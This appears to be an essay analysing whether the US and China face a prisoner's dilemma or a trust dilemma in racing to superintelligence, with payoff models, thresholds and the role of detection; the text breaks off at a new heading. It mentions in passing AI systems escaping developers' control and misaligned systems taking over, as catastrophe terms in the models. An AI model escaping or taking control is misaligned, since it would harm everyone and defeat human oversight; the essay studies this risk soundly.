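# Apparent incentives to cheat in a race to superintelligence, and what detection changes

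## The race and the two games used to describe it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system, not yet built, that would far exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists think the first state to build it could dominate all the others. People, mostly in the United States, now debate whether Washington should race China to ASI or seek an understanding that neither country will build it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level) first. Opponents of a race reply that both countries would be safer if both held back. Much then depends on whether either state would cheat, which here means secretly developing ASI while the other holds back, whether under a treaty or an informal understanding.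 A state might cheat because it wants the lead, or only because it suspects that its rival is already cheating.

The definition of ASI is somewhat imprecise. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a very similar one and note that the field has not agreed on any. Definitions of AGI also vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as a system that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold near today's median person. People also become more capable with better tools and textbooks, so any threshold based on human performance changes over time. Anyone drafting a ban on ASI would still have to choose one. The strategic argument depends less on the exact threshold than on what a state could do with a system well past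 it.

### What a lead might be worth

A decisive military advantage is a lead that would let its holder overpower every rival, even those with nuclear deterrents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case that ASI would provide one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects a state with ASI to have the equivalent of billions of tireless scientists and engineers, and to get through decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had had time to dig in. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared to an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one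 to three years in ASI could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve fast enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear forces, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

This claim assumes a lot about a technology that does not exist. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose a race, grant the claim for the sake of argument and explain what it requires. The military gains would have to arrive suddenly, because if they came gradually, other states could keep rough parity with their own projects, or see the danger early and interfere. ASI would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite as the main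 sceptic, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

The sceptics may well be right, but a government's incentives depend on what it believes. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to build ASI, or to strike first in a crisis, as one that is right to expect it.

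### Why a race could harm everyone in it

Katzke and Futerman argue that if ASI would be decisive, as advocates of racing claim, racing for it is extremely dangerous for the racer too.

The most immediate danger is war. A nuclear-armed state that saw its deterrent about to fail would have reason to attack the rival project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip plants. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not grasp what ASI means, but then the United States would have no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely given the energy, buildings and people involved. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They find it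 hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962.

The next danger is loss of control, in which developers can no longer constrain a system that acts in ways they did not intend. A system able to overpower every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. The sudden jump that makes ASI decisive would also leave little time to learn to control it, and competition would divert money and people from that work. Loss of control would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner, but a government that fears defeat more may race anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest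 that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is concentrated power. Whoever controlled a decisive weapon would have power over their own country's courts, legislature and army as well as over foreign states. If the United States raced to protect democracy and won, it might then lose its own democracy.

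The weight a government gives these dangers determines how it ranks the possible outcomes, and that ranking is the input to the game theory.

### Two states, four payoffs

The simplest model has two states. Each chooses once between restraint and racing, without seeing what the other chooses. From one state's point of view there are four possible results, and each has a letter:

| Letter | The state | Its rival | Usual name |
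|---|---|---|---|
| T | races | holds back | temptation |
| R | holds back | holds back | reward |
| P | races | races | punishment |
| S | holds back | races | sucker's payoff |

T is the payoff to a state that cheats while its rival holds back. It includes both any decisive advantage the state gains and any disaster it brings on itself by building ASI alone. S is the payoff to the state that holds back and finds out too late that its rival has cheated.

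A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. You can find one by checking, for each pair, whether either state would want to switch. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and when there are several, the concept doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather go together than go to their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

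The prisoner's dilemma is the game in which T > R > P > S. In the table below, the payoffs are ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing raises a state's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other holds back, and from 1 to 2 if the other races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both states rank it below mutual restraint.

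The trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or assurance game, has R > T and P > S. Swapping the 3s and 4s of the first table is enough to produce it:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states hold back, one that switches to racing now falls from 4 to 3, so neither wants to switch. If both race, one that stops alone still falls from 2 to 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race (leaving aside a third in which each state picks at random with fixed odds). Both states prefer the first, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

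The two games differ only in whether T or R is larger, and people who write about ASI disagree about which is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, with each state's security equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, a state that pauses to make its systems safer always loses ground to one that does not. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so the possibility that racing might ruin the winner cannot change the ranking of T and R. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, does include catastrophe. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a joint pause, partly because it lowers the risk, but the assumed payoffs mean each would gain more by advancing in secret. Katzke and Futerman put R above T because they think the dangers of building ASI outweigh the prize even for a state with no competitor.

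### Real and apparent incentives to cheat

Both sides in a trust dilemma want the same thing, yet they often fail to get it. To explain why, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together. If one leaves to catch a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers stag, but a hunter may leave because he suspects that another does not understand the plan or cannot resist a rabbit, or because he thinks someone else has such suspicions. Voicing the worry spreads it. States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Britain saw the new German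 fleet as a weapon aimed at it (correctly, Jervis thinks), while often overlooking that German trade and colonies were at the mercy of British ships. A state that arms purely out of fear can therefore give its rival good reason to arm too.

Jervis contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where there are "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". The distinction between real and apparent incentives to cheat comes from this remark. A real incentive remains even when a state knows that its rival is complying. T is greater than R, so the state would build ASI even if it could see into all of its rival's data centres. An apparent incentive exists only because the state doubts its rival's restraint. R is greater than T, so the state would not want to race if it knew that its rival was holding back. A state in a trust dilemma is still right to race if it has good grounds for suspicion.

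Advocates of racing tend to conflate the two games. Aschenbrenner's chapter rejects arms control for ASI because of "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to break out of an agreement. The incentive describes a prisoner's dilemma, while the fear in brackets would be enough by itself to prevent cooperation in a trust dilemma. States' behaviour doesn't show which game they are in, since a greedy state and a frightened one buy the same chips and build the same data centres.

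A government may not distinguish the two games in its own planning either. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither built. Without R, the payoff for that case, racing looks right in both games.

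### The two jobs of detection

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell other states' cooperation from their defection as one factor that affects whether rivals cooperate. That ability can help in two ways, and which one matters depends on the kind of incentive.

One use of detection is to reassure each side that the other is complying. Where the incentive to cheat is only apparent, this removes the reason to race without any need for threats. Jervis writes that inspection can ease the security dilemma if each side is ready to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Inspection then changes the sides' expectations but not their payoffs. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state which complies today will not turn aggressive later, though it can give warning.

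Detection's other job is deterrence. Where the incentive to cheat is real, proof of the rival's good behaviour does not help, and may even reassure a would-be cheater that cheating is safe. Detection has to lower the expected payoff of cheating. In the first table, a cheater whom nobody discovers gets 4. If the rival finds out early enough to start racing too, the cheater ends up with 2, which is less than the 3 it had under restraint. Deterrence therefore works only if the rival still has time to catch up and is willing to respond. In Gan's model, an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance.

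A state can know that it prefers restraint without knowing that its rival does, so it will want both evidence of compliance and a way to respond to cheating. The same inspectors and satellites might serve both purposes, and in practice they would probably have to.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe T and R directly for a technology that does not exist, so the evidence on real and apparent incentives is indirect. Formal models show what follows from assumed payoffs, beliefs and chances of discovery. They help identify which assumption an argument depends on, but they cannot establish that the assumption is true. In 1983, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* contended that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model has two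 players who move once, and that it treats each nation as a single rational actor even though the parties and agencies within it have competing aims.

Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises put people in these situations and record what they choose when they cannot see the other side's choice. They test behaviour that the models only assume, but at stakes far below national survival. The history of arms agreements involves real stakes, and includes states that raced against non-existent programmes and states that hid their own. However, the cases are few, and missiles and warheads are easier to count than AI capabilities. The most directly relevant evidence comes from technical estimates of what inspectors or intelligence agencies could notice in AI development today. A government can use these estimates to judge how well it might detect cheating, but whether detection would be enough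 to prevent it depends on which of the two games the government is in.

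## Models of payoffs: when cheating on a restrained rival would pay

A state has a real incentive to cheat only if T, the payoff from cheating, is greater than R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Several groups have modelled this comparison since late 2024. They disagree mostly about what numbers to use, although their papers' titles suggest that they disagree about which game the race is.

### An argument from the racers' own premises

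Katzke and Futerman make what they call an internal critique, which starts from the premises of people who want to race and reaches a conclusion those people would reject. One premise is that ASI gives its first builder a decisive military advantage. The other is that states act rationally, understand what ASI could do and put their own survival first, which international relations scholars call defensive realism. On this view, the United States would race to stop China from dominating it rather than to dominate China.

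The assumption that a state wants only to survive makes its payoff from mutual restraint (R) exceed its payoff from cheating on a restrained rival (T) almost by definition. Such a state values ASI only as protection against a rival's ASI, and a restrained rival has none. Building ASI would remove no present threat, and would add some risk of war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

One of their numerical examples illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. Suppose the United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States abstains, which it considers equally bad because China would either lose control or dominate. A survival-minded United States therefore builds, since 10% is the lower risk, even though it is gambling with everyone's lives. If it were sure that China would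 not build ASI, it would hold back, so the incentive to build is an apparent one that depends on the 20% estimate.

A state that also wants dominance for its own sake needs a different argument. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough for both countries to prefer restraint, but that is true only if the disaster is very bad compared to the value of dominance. Some advocates of racing do seem to want dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which is hard to read as a purely defensive aim.

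Many of the dangers come from racing, such as rivals skimping on safety to stay ahead, and these mostly lower P. A secret cheater has no competitor to beat, and nobody attacks it if nobody finds out. But it still has to hurry to finish before its rival notices, and the concentration of power at home is just as bad for a lone builder. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a project of this size could stay secret. On their assumptions, T is probably less bad than P, but it could easily be far below R.

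Their payoff table needs some care. They print it like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. Their table matches this only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column. Then R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a trust dilemma. By the usual convention, the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row, so cooperating would give 10 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other. This is presumably a slip, and it doesn't hurt the argument because the numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who copies the table into a model under the usual convention will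 get the wrong game.

### How big is the prize?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, arrive at the same ordering but drop the premise that winning would be decisive. They write about AGI, and extend the argument to any AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate the world. They begin with the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind, and change one number at a time:

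| Reason for the change | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than racers admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T and R tie |
| Restraint and cooperation cut the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

Lowering P does not change the incentive to cheat on a restrained rival. It only makes the outcome worse when both states race. Lowering T to 3 gives a state the same payoff whether it cheats on a restrained rival or holds back, but it still does better by racing against a rival that races. Racing therefore remains the cautious choice, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that it no longer dominates, which is correct on a strict definition. The trust dilemma appears only when they raise R.

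They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size. Even so, they may have set T too high. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: takeover by misaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with human ones), deliberate misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Solving technical alignment would eliminate only the first. Most of the others could still hit a country that built AGI alone, even long after it had "won", which is a reason to lower T as well as P.

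Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Defeating a rival might take something like level 30 against level 15, not the one-level lead that advocates of racing seem to assume will be enough at some point, and a lead that wide is hard to get. Military strength may depend mainly on having many weapons, which have to be manufactured. Rivals can copy a leading model by training on its answers. They could also steal it, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the fifth level can stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Rivals could also sabotage the project or bomb it. Fast self-improvement by AI might still open up a wide lead, but it would also make the developer more likely to lose control,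 in which case no country holds the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard these arguments as conclusive.

These doubts seem to apply more to an open race than to cheating on an agreement. The loser of a race is usually a few steps behind and still advancing, but a state that honours an agreement has stopped. A cheater's lead can therefore grow from one level to fifteen while nobody notices. A country with no advanced programme of its own may also be less able to use what it steals. T could thus be considerably higher than the prize for narrowly winning an open race, by an amount that depends on how long the cheater stays hidden.

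James Fearon doubts that advanced AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with huge economic and conventional superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, and leaders believe it, cheating would promise wealth and influence but not dominance.

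### The chance of catastrophe at which cheating stops paying

A short calculation can combine the size of the prize with the danger of building it. Set the value of mutual restraint at 0. If one state builds ASI, there is a probability p that it loses control, which gives both states a catastrophic payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W and its rival gets L. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and whoever does so faces the same probability p. The payoffs are:

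R = 0

T = (1 − p)W + pD

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD

Cheating on a restrained rival stops paying when T falls below 0, which happens when

p > W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so D = −9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Here are the payoffs on either side of it:

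| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Trust dilemma |

The incentive to cheat is real at a 5% risk of catastrophe, but at most apparent at 20%. The risk above which cheating stops being worthwhile would be 50% if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

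The threshold does not depend on L, the payoff from living under a rival's ASI, because L has no bearing on what a state should do when the rival is not building anything. However terrible that outcome would be, fear of it can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the public case for racing consists of descriptions of L. These are relevant if the rival might build, but they don't give a state any reason to cheat on a rival it trusts not to.

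The threshold depends on the value of 0 assigned to mutual restraint. If a government thinks the world without ASI is quite good, worth 0.5 on this scale, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. If it thinks that world is bad, say −0.5 because it expects slow decline or millions of deaths that ASI could have prevented, the threshold rises to 15%. Advocates of racing promise cures for disease, faster growth and slower ageing. Someone who believes them and thinks the danger is small will see waiting as a real loss.

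The calculation also assumes that a race is no riskier than a solo project, which nearly everyone in this debate would dispute. With the numbers above and a 20% chance of catastrophe for a lone builder, P falls below S once a race raises the chance of catastrophe above about 29%. A state would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, because losing the race would be less bad than joining it. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton took this position on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

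Estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold. Roussel and colleagues note that the median forecast of human extinction from AI is often around 5%, but that in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. They use 15%, which also covers disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control. With D = −9, a government using the 5% forecast would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and one using 15% would be in a trust dilemma. These estimates are therefore a weak basis for classifying the ASI race as either one.

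### A leader and a laggard

States are not equally close to ASI, and a state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues build this into their model. Each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses and accepts none. A state's safety level s is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses. Four other quantities determine what it should do:

- Δ, the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth
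- σ, the uncertainty about the technology
- w, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is one half when there is no head start and approaches 1 as Δ grows relative to σ. Racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. For σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the multiplier is about 4.5, so a state that would have had an even chance wins 82% of the time. If there is no loss of control, the loser receives 1 − w. A loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by C, whichever state caused it.

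Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. Let ℓ be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The state prefers to hold back against a restrained rival, so that R exceeds T, when

C > [w/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × ℓ − 1

and it prefers to hold back even against a racing rival, so that S exceeds P, when

C > [sw/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × ℓ − 1

The table gives results for five cases, all with s = 0.85. In the last two, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

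| Case | C above which it holds back if its rival does | C above which it holds back even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, w = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, w = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". For two equal states in the first case, a C below 1.6 gives Preemption, where both race. A C between 1.6 and 8.9 gives Trust, where either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds, so the doubts about the prize favor restraint here as well.

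The remaining world, Subversion, requires a gap between the states. For the leader and laggard in the table, if C is 2.5, the leader pauses regardless, because it will probably win anyway and a race would only add danger. The laggard races because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. So only the laggard has an incentive to cheat. If C is above 3.6, the laggard holds back too.

The weakest part of the model is its account of a pause. When both states pause, their chances of winning still add up to one, so one state safely gets ASI and the other loses. For two equal states with w = 1, R is therefore 0.5, the value of a coin toss between victory and defeat. That describes two countries building ASI slowly and carefully, whereas under the moratorium in the paper's title nobody would build it at all. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but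 because one state always wins, σ only adds noise to which one does. A higher σ makes restraint easier because speed gives less of an advantage.

To model an actual halt, let m be the value of a world without ASI, on a scale where losing to a rival's ASI is 0 and winning is 1, and assume that a state which has stopped cannot win. Cheating then yields 0.85 − 0.15C, so a state holds back if C is above (0.85 − m)/0.15. This threshold is 2.3 instead of 1.6 when m is 0.5, 4 when m is 0.25, and 0.7 when m is 0.75. It depends heavily on how satisfied a government is with the world as it stands, which the original model leaves out. A government that sees itself as losing under the existing order has to fear ASI much more before it will give up pursuing it.

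Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew 30,000 signatures, to polls in which most Americans see AI as a risk to humanity, to the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and to President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is suggestive at best. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, polls don't measure how anyone weighs catastrophe against victory, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for general readers from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, the same team grants that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm. They claim only to have refuted the view that a moratorium must go against a state's self-interest, and the model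 supports that claim.

### The RAND models

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, has published two models that start from the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added danger to everyone. In the usual letters:

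R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T shows that cheating pays only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, it equals 2.4. With c = 1, T is 7.4 against an R of 6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, T falls to 5.4 and the game becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Despite their paper's title, they don't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Their condition has the same form as the catastrophe threshold, and a high enough c gives Katzke and Futerman's conclusion.

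In this model, P is always greater than S. Once one country accelerates, both bear the whole of c, and the second country adds nothing to it by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger, and that they assume AGI will certainly arrive. Restraint in their model means building AGI more slowly, as it effectively does for Roussel and colleagues, so neither model directly tests a ban.

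Abraham and colleagues then let the game run in rounds, since countries revise their plans all the time. In each round there is a probability k that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Call these R′ when both keep to the baseline, T′ for a country that accelerates alone, and P′ when both accelerate. Suppose each country promises to keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and after that to accelerate forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The promise holds if

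c + [k/(1 − k)](R′ − P′) > (1 − k)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + k(T′ − P′)

The left-hand side is what a cheater would lose over time, and the right-hand side is what it would gain immediately. Take the example with c = 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, and let R′ = 1, T′ = 1.2 and P′ = 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the right-hand side is 0.6, so both countries keep to the baseline. At 50%, the sides are 1.2 and 1.4, and the agreement fails. Countries with a real incentive to cheat might therefore restrain each other for years and then stop when AGI seems close.

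This depends on R′ being larger than P′, meaning that ordinary AI yields a higher payoff when both countries go slowly. That may be wrong, because faster development brings better products sooner, and companies evidently think it is worth paying for. If P′ is larger than R′, a long wait for AGI makes cooperation harder. The grim trigger also requires that each country can see what the other did in the last round.

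Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He models the United States and China, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition worse, whereas repeated play can help in the other model. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, from misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology. Root and Abraham and colleagues both start from the assumption most favourable to racing, and in both models racing is avoidable only when there is a large shared danger.

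### Whose payoffs?

All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of preferences, which may be their most serious problem. A country's citizens might rank R above T while the people who make the decision rank T above R.

A leader may gain more from winning, or less from restraint, than the country does. Katzke and Futerman, for example, count the concentration of power as a cost to the United States. It is a cost to citizens, but it could be the largest benefit to the person who ended up in control. A leader who valued winning nine times as much as the government in the earlier calculation, and feared catastrophe equally, would have W = 9 and D = −9. His threshold would be 50% instead of 10%, so at a 20% chance of catastrophe he would cheat even on a rival he fully trusted. An ageing ruler who hoped that ASI would extend his life might give restraint a negative value, as might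 a politician who expected to lose office before a treaty brought benefits. Roussel and colleagues mention the American election cycle as one such pressure.

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of development. If companies set it instead, the relevant T includes their profits, and their shareholders bear only a small share of the harm from any catastrophe.

But loss of control would kill or disempower a president along with everyone else, and a ruler who already holds great power has more to lose than most. Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an ASI project run by ambitious subordinates. It is hard to say whether these considerations favor cheating on balance, and the answer probably differs between Washington and Beijing and from one leader to the next. Neither government can find out by asking the other, since a leader who planned to cheat would claim to fear ASI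 as much as one who really did.

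## Models of belief: how fear of a rival creates an incentive to cheat

A government that doesn't know its rival's preferences has to guess what the rival will do. In a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice only if the government is confident enough that its rival will hold back too.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Let q be the probability, in a state's own estimate, that its rival is holding back. The state's expected payoffs are:

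Holding back: qR + (1 − q)S

Racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Holding back is better when the first line is larger than the second, which rearranges to

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

The left-hand side is what the state saves by not cheating on a restrained rival, multiplied by the chance that the rival is restrained. The right-hand side is what it loses by being unprepared, multiplied by the chance that the rival is racing. Solving for q gives the critical belief, q*:

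q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so q* = 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9. A state with those payoffs does better to hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival is holding back, even if it thinks the rival is probably building ASI in secret. If S is −50 and nothing else changes, q* = 51/(8 + 51), or about 86%.

Each state holds back only if its trust in the other reaches its own threshold (q*). In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of economic models of conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) express this threshold as the most doubt a state can tolerate (1 − q*). They point out that one side's trust is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose everyone knows that state A would honour an agreement, but A doubts B too much to hold back. B can see this, so it expects A to race and races too,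 even though it never doubted A's motives.

### Does more danger mean less need for trust?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the critical belief falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. They think this gap is enormous, and conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. But the gap they describe is R − P, which does not appear in the formula. Lowering P reduces q* if T and S stay the same, but q* rises if S falls further than P. For example, setting P = −9 and S = −50 widens the gap between R and P from 9 to 19, but raises the critical belief from 11% to 84%.

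So whether danger makes restraint easier or harder depends on which danger is large. The danger of building ASI lowers T and the danger of war during a race lowers P, and both make restraint easier. The danger of living under a rival's ASI lowers S, which makes restraint harder.

The table shows how the first and last of these have opposing effects. As before, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe −9 and mutual restraint 0, and the two racers are equally likely to finish first. L is the payoff from living under a rival's ASI. It did not affect whether cheating on a restrained rival is worthwhile, but it has a large effect on q*.

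| Chance that whoever builds ASI loses control | q* if L = −1 | q* if L = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Katzke and Futerman are right that a state needs less trust if it fears ASI itself, as both columns show. But a state that thinks domination by its rival would be as bad as extinction needs much more trust than one that thinks it would merely be bad. Advocates of racing mostly belong in the right-hand column, and so does the state that Katzke and Futerman describe, which puts its own survival above everything. At a 20% chance of losing control, that state would need to be 80% sure that its rival would not cheat. Imperfect verification could provide that much confidence, but I doubt many people would call such verification "far from perfect".

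### Ten per cent against twenty

The same formula fits Katzke and Futerman's example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. Put either disaster at −1 and safety at 0. The United States is close enough to finish first whatever China does, so T and P are both −0.1. R is 0 and S is −1. Then

q* = (−0.1 + 1) / ((0 + 0.1) + (−0.1 + 1)) = 0.9

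The United States needs to be 90% sure that China will not build. It is only 80% sure, so it builds.

If the 20% estimate fell to 10%, the United States would be indifferent, and at 5% it would halve its risk by abstaining. The estimate could fall without any change in China's behaviour, for instance because a reliable monitoring system kept finding nothing. The United States would also hold back, despite its doubts about China, if it put the risk of losing control at 25%.

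The example also assumes that the United States gets no second chance if China starts first. S would be much less frightening to a state that expected to notice a rival's project in time to catch up.

A leader may be unsure how close its rival is, as well as whether the rival is trying. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uncertainty about a rival's progress pushes the leader to deploy AGI early. If reliable monitoring confirms that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the competition and weigh only the benefits and dangers of its own system. The leader doesn't have to trust the rival's intentions, but it does have to be confident that the rival has no hidden project, and the reassurance lasts only as long as the rival stays behind.

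China may be making the same calculation. If it also sees a 10% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that the other side will build superintelligence, it builds too. Both 20% estimates then turn out to be far too low, and each side takes the other's project as proof that it was right to worry.

### Fear of the other side's fear

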